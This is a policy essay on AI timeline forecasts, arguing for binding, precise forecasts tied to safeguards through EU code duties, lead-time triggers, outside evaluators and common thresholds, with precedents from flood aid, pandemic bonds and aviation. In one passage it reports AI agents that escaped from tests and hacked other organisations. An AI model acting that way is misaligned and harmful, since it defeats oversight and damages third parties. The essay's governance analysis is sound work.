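Those three forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, a small research group that expects AGI very soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts expects it much later. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)). Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047. The table multiplies the experts' chances for each date by 80%, which is only a rough guide because each figure is a median across many people.

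| Who and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI on sale that beats a top-tenth professional at 90% or more of the tasks in every desk job, for at most five times the cost of human labour | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI so good at AI research that a company would rather keep it than the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
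| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The November figures come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Comparing their 2027 date for an AI researcher with the panel's 2050 date for AGI would be misleading, because an AI could be superb at AI research and still be a poor lawyer. The event in the last row is a closer match, but it is harder to achieve than the panel's version of AGI, so the disagreement is larger than it looks.

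Other differences reduce the gap. The panel's AGI must be on sale at a limited price, and most panellists must agree that it exists. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the panel's requirements add five years, and there is a 50% chance of a slowdown that prevents the event altogether, the group's 35–65% before 2028 becomes about 18–33% before 2033. The panel expects roughly the same probability, but by 2039. Those allowances are generous, so definitions probably explain less of the gap than real disagreement about AI progress does. The panel also answered six months earlier, before much of the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast.

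Much of the disagreement is about what happens after AI can do AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that people with long timelines expect a bottleneck at this point, because AI would need data from other fields to match experts there. Evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic doesn't settle whether that bottleneck will appear.

Wording can matter more in forecasts about policy, where an exact resolution criterion can exclude an event that most readers would think the forecast covered. In June 2026 the panel put a 50% chance on the US, the UK or the EU restricting the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the ban didn't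 count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

### Numbers that readers trust too much

A numerical forecast looks like a measurement, and people who repeat it tend to drop the caveats. Decision-makers may then act with more confidence than the forecaster had.

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are valuable even when each is unlikely. Many readers took the year as a firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Even the most likely year can have a low probability. If the chances for 2027 to 2030 are 20%, 15%, 12% and 10%, then 2027 is the most likely year,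 but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030.

Even the Forecasting Research Institute misdescribed one of its own survey results. It had asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" to describe AI progress by the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. But if 23% of the panel chose "rapid", another description would have been more popular. The institute corrected its report after a reader objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

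A guess can also become the basis for a firmer-looking forecast. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had sped up to 1.9 times its earlier pace, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. That implies a speed-up from AI of about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7, the figure that most influenced Lifland and colleagues' new forecast. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. With the same 80%, the speed-up from AI could range from about 1.1 to 2.5. The AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so the model, the measurement, or both could be wrong.

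The best reply to the case for imprecision is that readers misunderstand vague words too, and those misunderstandings are harder to correct. *AI 2027* could state exactly how the year 2027 differed from its writers' medians. Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, could later show which step in the AI Futures Project's reasoning those findings didn't support. Sherman Kent's colleagues, by contrast, all approved the phrase "a serious possibility" without noticing that their interpretations of it differed by as much as 60 percentage points. In Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser's experiment, the officials who read percentages also didn't become more reckless.

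### Near dates and races

The argument about racing holds only if a rival believes the forecast, does not already expect AGI that soon, is able to speed up, and cuts back on safety when it does.

Suppose a government is considering a crash programme that costs 20 and would be worth 100 if AGI arrives within five years. The programme is worth starting if the chance of that is above 20%. A published forecast that raises the government's estimate from 15% to 40% would lead it to start racing, while one that raises it from 30% to 40% would change nothing, because the government was going to race anyway. The argument for imprecision is therefore weakest for leading AI companies that already expect AGI soon, even though it comes up most often among them. It is stronger for governments that haven't decided whether to race.

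A near date can also strengthen the case for slowing down. Lifland and colleagues used their forecast to call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They also warned that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future. If theft would halve the value of winning, the crash programme in the example is worth starting only above 40%.

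One weakness of this reply is that a pause needs several parties to agree, whereas one government can start a race alone. An official who expects rivals to respond badly has a legitimate reason to keep a forecast from the public, but not to avoid making one.

### Plans tied to one date

Planners who expect one future may spend their money preparing for it and find it hard to change course when something else happens. Mengesha and colleagues cite Britain, where pandemic influenza topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020. Its preparations did not account for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. Britain's error was about the disease, not the date, but a date can mislead planners in the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society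 exposed.

AI forecasts also change quickly. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028 (AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)), and by August it was November 2027. A company that had based its security plan on the first date would by then have been planning for automated coding to arrive about two years later than his current median.

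This is a good argument against a *single* date. Forecasters can address it by publishing a range and revising it on a schedule, and planners can address it by funding the work in stages. If the first six months take 10% of a project's budget, a forecast that justifies spending that 10% doesn't commit anyone to spending the rest.

### Preparing without a date

Some planners try to avoid dates altogether, for example by using if-then commitments like Anthropic's, an approach that Holden Karnofsky argued for in 2024. People who expect a dangerous capability in 2027 and people who expect it in 2050 can support the same commitment, because it requires little until a test finds the capability.

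Capability-based planning starts from what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. Defence planners already use it, and Mengesha and colleagues adapted it to AI. They considered biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and AI-enabled concentration of power. For each threat, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations.

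Raters then consider each government capability, such as containing an AI system already in use, against each scenario. They ask whether it applies, whether officials could deploy it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Finally, the government picks a rule for choosing among capabilities. Under a "no-regret" rule, it favours those that help in many scenarios without backfiring, while under a worst-case rule, it favours those with no substitute in the most severe scenarios.

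In a pilot, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that result holds up, ministers could start on both without agreeing about timelines. The evidence is slight, because the researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice.

The method also relies on probabilities more than it appears to. Suppose the power to shut down a data centre helps in six of eight scenarios, and a stockpile of protective equipment helps in the other two. Counting scenarios favours the shutdown power by three to one. But if the two stockpile scenarios have a combined probability of 70%, the stockpile is more likely to be useful. Counting scenarios treats all eight as equally likely, which is itself a forecast. Mengesha and colleagues accept equal weights because they don't trust anyone's estimates of the odds,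 and point out that a government can add its own weights.

### When a warning comes too late

Both methods still require looking ahead. The raters in the pilot thought governments could not use most of the capabilities in time unless they prepared beforehand.

Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and testing gives three months' warning of a dangerous capability. If the capability arrives on 1 January 2029, the warning comes on 1 October 2028. A company that starts work that day finishes on 1 April 2030, after 15 months without protection. To finish in time, it has to start by 1 July 2027, 15 months before the warning, so someone must have forecast the need by then.

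If B is the time needed to build the safeguard and W is the warning time, the forecast must come at least B − W before the warning. A company can shorten B by doing the design work and getting permits early. It can lengthen W by setting the warning to trigger at a lower level of ability, though this causes more false alarms. Faster progress shortens W. If AI starts improving twice as fast, a warning time of three months falls to six weeks, and the forecast for a safeguard that takes 18 months to build has to come 16.5 months before the warning.

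The forecast only needs to show whether the capability is likely enough to arrive before the safeguard is ready that work should start. It doesn't need to name the month of arrival. A company that acts on a 10% risk from automated coding and needs 18 months to build a safeguard would have had to start between July and December 2025, depending on which of the three August forecasts it used. Under all three, it was already late, even though their medians differed by more than two years.

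### How to recognise evasion

A speaker who won't name a date may be honest about weak evidence or may be avoiding a duty. Readers can better judge which by checking whether the speaker gives a range, says what would change it, and gives investors and regulators the same range.

An honest but uncertain executive might put the chance of AGI at 10% by 2028 and 80% by 2045, and add that the first figure would double if AI could run a month-long research project without help by next summer. Next summer, outsiders could check whether the executive had changed the estimate. Someone who says only that "nobody can predict this" hasn't ruled anything out, so no evidence could oblige them to change their mind.

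The AI Futures Project does well on the first two questions. It publishes ranges and explains its revisions, and its members have graded their own work. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Google DeepMind's record is more mixed, because its April 2025 paper was much vaguer about AGI than the public forecasts of Shane Legg, one of its founders. The company and Legg may simply disagree, but a company that wanted to be clear could publish the range of views among its leaders.

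Consistency between audiences is the hardest to fake, because securities filings are public and regulators can compare them with what a company tells officials. A company can still give each audience a different amount of detail. For example, it might show a regulator confidential test results that it withholds from investors, as long as it gives both the same probability.

An evasive speaker could still pass by giving everyone the same range, but one too wide to affect any decision, such as "between 1% and 99% by 2035." Listeners can ask which decision the range would change. Lifland's August range, with a 10% date in 2027 and a 90% date in 2070, was also very wide, but it gave a company that needed 18 months to build a safeguard reason to start work.

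## Rules that make forecasts binding

A regulator can press an AI company harder than a journalist can to say which decision its forecast would change. In the European Union, most of the leading AI companies have agreed to estimate when their models will become more dangerous. Governments could go further by letting outsiders decide when a model has crossed a threshold, by tying safeguards to forecasts, or by fining companies that stay vague. Companies have ways around all of these rules, some easier to block than others.

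### The EU's duty to estimate

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or a loss of control over AI. They can show they comply by following a voluntary code, which independent experts prepared and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The duty to forecast is in the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

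A company that signs must write a safety framework that divides risks into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the company's model has reached. For each risk with tiers, the company then estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a time range or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies.

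This is close to a duty to make a precise forecast, since a measurable tier defines the event and much of the test for whether it has happened. But a company can give a range of years without a probability. "2027 to 2030" could mean that the company is almost certain of those years or only that it thinks they are more likely than others. The company also judges for itself whether its model has crossed a tier.

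Companies must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it. The public gets at most a summary, from which companies may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office must also treat what companies tell it about future developments as "subject to change". A company that misses its estimate therefore hasn't broken a promise. This spares it the trouble the Reserve Bank of Australia had when people took its guidance that interest rates were unlikely to rise before 2024 as a commitment.

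The duty requires every company to make a forecast, so a company cannot justify its silence by saying it has none to disclose. The AI Office can ask for the forecast and need not accept "nobody can predict this" as an answer.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can withdraw its signature at any time and try to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

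The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. But the AI Office prefers to begin with private technical discussions.

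By 6 December 2026, the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its requests for information (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month or in January. They would concern AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked other organisations, so they may reveal little about how the Commission would treat a poor timeline estimate.

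### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary under the code. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. At the top cyber tier, for example, a model equipped with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The summary does not estimate when OpenAI's models will reach any of these tiers.

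OpenAI's main safety framework uses the same wording for "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI found early evidence of that ability in Astra about three months after publishing the summary. An estimate in the summary would have shown the public whether OpenAI expected this.

OpenAI may well have made an estimate and given it to the AI Office. Rivals could learn a good deal about unreleased models from the expected date of a new hacking ability, so OpenAI would have a reason to remove it from the public version. An omission from Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy would be even weaker evidence that no estimate exists, because Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties.

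METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies to adapt, has a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". For each risk, a company fills in the probability that it will exceed its current tier within a stated number of months. It also gives the times by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having done so, along with its reasons, assumptions and main uncertainties.

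For example, a company might forecast a 10% chance of exceeding its cyber tier within 8 months, 30% within 18, 50% within 30 and 90% within 70 (these numbers are invented). METR's sample cyber tier is fairly easy to test. A model reaches it when it solves half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The AI Office could score such a forecast after 18 months.

The AI Office would be slow to learn much about the forecasters, though. If seven companies each gave one probability a year for each of four risks, the office would collect 28 forecasts a year. At that rate, it would take about 12 years to gather the roughly 340 settled questions needed to tell two similar forecasters apart. Very large errors would show up sooner.

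### Letting outsiders decide

A company that has to act once its model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. One remedy is to have someone else decide. At present companies mostly judge themselves. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), welcomes the latest changes but criticises the company for still relying on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

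Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has had the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic). The reviewers can criticise the reports' findings, but Anthropic still makes them. In June 2026 the company proposed a law that would require developers to test their models, publish the results and answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results" (Anthropic (2026)). The EU's AI Office can already commission independent evaluations that include access to a model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

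The main danger is capture, in which the outside body comes to serve the companies it judges. An evaluator may hope a company will hire it again, or may depend on the company for access to its models. The EU code offers some protection to outside evaluators who study a model after its release. They must not depend on the company financially, and the company can't normally delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

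Changing how evaluators are chosen and paid could help too. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a trial, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked again. The auditors became more honest and the factories polluted less. An AI regulator could copy this, but it would have far fewer evaluators to choose from, because only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced models.

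### Treating doubt as a crossing

A rule can also require a company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company can rule it out. Anthropic added safeguards on this basis in May 2025. OpenAI reports having treated models as over a threshold, even without direct evidence, when it was "unable to rule out" that they were. METR notes that Google took a similar precaution over biological weapons with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

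This default suits the quick tests that companies have, because these are better at clearing a model than at proving it dangerous.

Suppose companies build 200 models, 20 of them dangerous, and each dangerous model causes a loss of 100 unless safeguards prevent it. A quick test clears 108 of the 180 harmless models and wrongly clears one dangerous model. If companies must protect every model the test doesn't clear, they protect 91 and leave one dangerous model unprotected. Now suppose they only have to protect models that a slow laboratory study proves dangerous, and the study identifies half of the dangerous models and wrongly flags no harmless ones. They then protect 10 models and leave 10 dangerous ones unprotected.

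| Rule | Total cost if each safeguard costs 2 | Total cost if the only safeguard is a pause costing 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect unless the test clears the model | 282 | 5,560 |
| Protect only if the study proves danger | 1,020 | 1,600 |

When safeguards are cheap, the default is a much better rule than waiting for proof, even though 72 of the 91 models it protected were harmless. But if the default requires an expensive pause, it costs more than three times as much as waiting for proof. The default also applies more often as AI improves, because fewer models fail the quick tests and so become exempt.

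Companies therefore have the strongest reason to drop the default just as it starts to matter most. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause when it expected to reach the next thresholds within two years. A signatory can leave the EU code even more easily. Putting the default into law would make it harder to remove, because legislators would have to vote publicly to repeal it, but Congress still abolished Medicare's cost-control board before the board had done anything.

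A government could require a company to give a year's notice before leaving or weakening a commitment, and to explain the change publicly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise without a record of changes and the reasons for them. The EU code requires such a record, and OpenAI has promised to publish its reasons for important changes within 30 days.

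### Starting a safeguard on a forecast

Outside evaluators and the rule-out default deal with models that already exist, which is too late for a safeguard that takes 18 months to build. Under a lead-time trigger, a company would have to start building the safeguard once there was more than a set chance that its models would cross the threshold before the safeguard was ready.

Signatories of the EU code have already accepted a loose version of a lead-time trigger. They must act before going further with a model if they can foresee that its risks will "soon" be unacceptable. But Samwald and colleagues don't define "soon". A lead-time trigger replaces it with the time it takes to build the safeguard.

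Suppose the rule sets the level at 10%. A regulator then needs only one figure from METR's template, the time within which the company sees a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build, work on it must start when that figure falls to 18 months. The forecasts below are invented.

| Date of forecast | 10% chance of crossing within | Time left before work must start |
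|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 30 months | 12 months |
| July 2027 | 22 months | 4 months |
| January 2028 | 15 months | None: 3 months too late |

The company forecasts only in January and July, so it doesn't discover until January 2028 that it has passed the trigger. If it starts building then, it finishes in July 2029, three months after the date by which it sees a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. To avoid this, the rule should add the gap between forecasts to the building time, which raises the limit from 18 months to 24. The company would then start in July 2027 and finish in January 2029, three months before that date. The EU code requires companies to review their frameworks only once a year, so a trigger based on those reviews would need a limit of 30 months, and work would start in January 2027.

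The level the government sets is also the risk of being late that it accepts. If a company starts at exactly 10%, a model has a one-in-ten chance of crossing the threshold before the safeguard is ready. A lower level reduces that chance but makes companies pay for more safeguards long before they need them. The rule also needs a fallback for when a model crosses the threshold first, such as keeping the model in secure testing until the safeguard is finished.

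A company that wants to put off the cost can understate its forecast. Suppose it believes there is a 15% chance of crossing the capability threshold in time but reports 9%. On average, the lie worsens its Brier score by only (0.15 − 0.09)² = 0.0036. If delaying the work saves the company 2, a fine based on the score would have to be about 556 per point to cancel the gain (2/0.0036). At that rate, a company that honestly forecast 10% and then crossed the threshold would pay about 450 (0.81 × 556). Few regulators would impose such a fine, and most companies would be unwilling to forecast under one.

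Inspecting a company's documents would expose dishonest forecasts better than scoring the forecasts against outcomes. If a company reports a probability of 9%, a single outcome can't prove that it lied, but an internal budget that assumes 15% can. A regulator could therefore require companies to report the same forecasts they use for their own planning, and punish those that report different ones, though companies might respond by putting less in writing.

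The regulator could also get a forecast from an outside panel and start the clock on the panel's date or the company's, whichever was earlier. Euro-area governments above the deficit limit made less optimistic budget forecasts where a fiscal council published its own. The panel would know less about unreleased models, and forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress, so this would catch only some of the forecasts that companies had biased toward a later date. Joint forecasts by several companies, which the EU code allows, are a weaker check because the companies would all benefit from a later date.

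### Making silence expensive

In the earlier example, a leader chose to stay vague because publishing a forecast would bring a gain of 10 but an expected loss of 16. A penalty of 7 for staying vague would change that choice, since publishing would leave the leader only 6 worse off. A penalty of 5 would not be enough.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But a company can answer such a request without saying much.

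If the leader publishes "between one and ten years, subject to considerable uncertainty" and the regulator accepts this as a forecast, the leader faces no penalty, takes on no duty and risks almost no blame. The leader prefers that to losing either 6 or 7, so a penalty for silence will mostly produce vague forecasts like this one unless it applies to them too.

AI companies already describe risk in vague terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* noted that the companies' thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. The EU code also allows companies to estimate the probability and severity of a harm with a word such as "moderate".

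A regulator could require a form like METR's, which a company can't complete without numbers. The company could still give an evasively wide range, such as a 10% chance within one month, a 50% chance within five years and a 90% chance within fifty. But under a lead-time trigger set at 10%, it would then have to start building safeguards at once. That would cost the company money, so the two rules work better together.

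If the penalty is too high, a company with no basis for a forecast will invent one. The regulator can reduce this risk by accepting wide ranges when the company explains them, and by asking what evidence would narrow them.

### A common set of thresholds

A strict rule achieves little if each company can choose a lax threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a common minimum threshold for all companies and a shared way of measuring it. Any company could still set a stricter threshold.

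The leading companies' thresholds for cyberattacks were hard to compare. OpenAI defined its "high" level by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defined its threshold by how much extra harm a model might cause. The two described roughly the same danger, but a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold because it had dropped the category when it rewrote its policy in February.

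Anterola and colleagues would translate such thresholds into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and by the damage each success causes. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and adjust for how widely the company releases the model.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, of which 1% succeed and cause $1 million of damage each, for a total of $100 million. If AI raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the total rises to $300 million, an increase of $200 million. Suppose also that offering the model only to vetted customers would cut the added damage to 30% of that, or $60 million. Under a common limit of $100 million in added damage, the company could sell the model to vetted customers but not to the public.

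The result is only as reliable as its inputs, many of which Anterola and colleagues chose for illustration. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A limit of 0.1% extra harm would be $500 million based on their estimate and about $17 million based on the FBI figure.

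Small errors also multiply. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. At 60% a step, it succeeds about 8% of the time. A company that slightly underestimated its model's skill at each step could report less than half of the true harm.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to set any common minimum. For AI research, they suggest measuring the usual rate of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. They think this covers the thresholds of all three companies. But this check can detect faster progress only after it has begun, so a regulator would still need forecasts for any safeguard that takes a long time to build.

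Common thresholds also need someone to enforce them. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for doing so, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.

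The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people. It would also allow the government to require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Officials would need an agreed measure of progress to do this. Most of the act's provisions would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, nine months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

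## Arrangements that make forecasts welcome

Fines and triggers put pressure on leaders who would rather stay vague. A government can also change what a leader gains or loses by publishing a forecast. In the earlier example, publishing was worth 10 to the leader but brought expected blame of 4 and an expected burden of 12 from the duty it might trigger. Halving the blame lowers the total loss only from 16 to 14, so the leader stays vague. Halving the burden as well lowers it to 8, and the leader publishes. Even with neither halved, the leader would publish if the forecast became worth more than 16, perhaps because it released money for work the leader already wanted.

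### Flood relief that arrives before the flood

In forecast-based aid, donors set money aside and agree in advance which forecast will release it and how aid agencies will spend it. The United Nations' plan for floods on Bangladesh's Jamuna River, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), received final approval on 26 June 2020. Eight days later, a ten-day forecast put the chance of a severe flood in mid-July above 50%. The UN's emergency fund immediately released $5.2 million to three agencies, its fastest payment ever, according to the United Nations' *UN helps monsoon-affected river communities in Bangladesh before peak flooding hits*. On 11 July, a five-day forecast of the water level met the plan's second trigger, which was the signal for the agencies to start distributing aid.

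One of the agencies, the World Food Programme, sent 4,500 taka (about $53, or two weeks' food) to each of 23,434 poor households through a mobile payment service. More than half received it on 14 July. On average, the money came seven days before the water peaked in the household's area. After the 2019 floods, similar UN cash aid had arrived about 100 days after the peak.

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of the early cash by comparing recipients with people on the same aid lists who did not receive it because they had no working account with the payment company. The main survey covered 9,038 households 10 to 12 weeks after the payments.

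| Outcome | Without the cash | With the cash (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Took some action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Children had eaten three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The figures for going without food come from a smaller survey five months after the payments, which relied on people's memories of the flood. By then, life satisfaction and children's meals no longer differed between the two groups, but adults in the households that got the cash were eating better.

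The researchers could not assign the cash at random, and recipients were slightly better educated than non-recipients. They compared early cash with no cash rather than with cash sent just after the flood, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. The payment may have helped partly by warning people that a flood was coming.

The agencies had good reason to welcome this forecast, because it obliged them to hand out someone else's money, which they already wanted to do. A false alarm would have done little harm, because the money would still have gone to poor families who needed food. The agencies didn't make the river forecast, so they couldn't exaggerate it to get the money. The river reached the trigger again in July 2024, and the fund paid out $6.2 million, according to the Daily Sun's *UN disburses $6.2M to support vulnerable flood-hit families in Bangladesh*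 (2024).

### Pandemic bonds that paid late

The World Bank also agreed in advance when to release disaster money, but required proof that the disaster had begun. In 2017 it sold bonds and similar contracts to investors, who would lose some or all of their money if a serious epidemic spread among poor countries. In return, donor governments paid them premiums.

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payout. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. The virus had to kill at least 250 people in developing countries, including at least 20 in each of two countries, and cases there had to be growing exponentially. On 17 April 2020, 11 weeks after the World Health Organization issued its highest alert, an independent company confirmed that COVID-19 had met every condition. The Bank then divided $195.84 million among 64 countries and finished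 the transfers by the end of September.

The flood plan depended on a forecast, whereas the bonds depended on a determination that an epidemic was already spreading. Bodo Ellmers of the Global Policy Forum called this a fundamental flaw in the bonds, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in Covid-19 response* (2020). The bonds' conditions also meant that they paid nothing when Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020, because it killed very few people in neighbouring countries. A separate World Bank fund, which a committee could release within days, paid $61.4 million towards fighting the outbreak.

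The World Bank has a partial defence. When COVID-19 met the conditions for a payout, the eligible countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases, although many of them were testing very few people. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, much less than the payout. But the Bank did not renew the scheme when the bonds expired that July.

The conditions were strict because investors stood to lose money when the bonds paid, and they wanted terms that nobody could dispute or manipulate. A forecast could have released the money sooner, but investors would then have had to accept losses based on someone's estimate. That is easier to accept with a ten-day river forecast backed by decades of records than with a forecast about a new virus. AI forecasts are more like the latter, so anyone who stands to lose money when an AI trigger is met will probably want to wait for proof too.

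### Protecting companies whose forecasts prove wrong

In 1995 the US Congress tried to make companies less afraid of forecasting by creating a "safe harbour", which protects them from some lawsuits by investors. Under the US Code, a company isn't liable for a forecast that proves wrong if it labelled it as a forecast and gave important reasons why it might be wrong. Even without those warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false or misleading. The protection covers plans for products as well as forecasts of profit.

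The protection has large gaps. It doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares or stop the government from suing. It applies only to suits under securities law, so it would not protect an AI company from a hospital suing over a cyberattack. It also doesn't require a company to update an old forecast. And a company gets the same protection for saying "soon" as for saying "30% by the end of 2028", so the law does little to encourage precision.

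Technology and drug companies issued more forecasts after the law passed, according to Newswise's description of a study by Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson. The study covered 1,178 earnings and sales forecasts from 1994 and 1996. The increase came mainly from long-range forecasts of good news and short-range forecasts of bad news. There was some evidence that forecasts also became more detailed. But the study compared only two years, and the US securities regulator had concluded that the law had little effect.

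Making lawsuits harder can also reduce forecasting. In 1999 a US appeals court made it harder for investors to sue companies in nine western states. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) gives figures from the study by Houston and colleagues described earlier. Before the ruling, companies in those states issued about the same number of forecasts as similar companies elsewhere. Three years after it, they averaged 2.5 a year, compared with 3.5 for the others. When the Supreme Court set a more uniform standard in 2007, the western companies became more likely to forecast again.

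Robinson, Skinner and Wang say such results conflict because some managers are more afraid of being sued for a mistake and others for silence. A safe harbour for AI forecasts should therefore protect honest mistakes without protecting companies that hide what they know. Once the blame for a wrong forecast is halved, a penalty of 5 for staying silent would be enough to make the leader publish.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

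On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

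The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. It had received no reports after six months, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The airline pilots' union said that the FAA could not be the recipient. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over in April 1976. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

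Pilots can avoid a fine or a suspended licence by reporting a violation to NASA within ten days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that the violation must be unintentional and can't involve an accident or a crime, and the pilot must have had a clean record for the previous five years. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule. NASA removes names from the reports, destroys the originals, and says it has never revealed who sent one.

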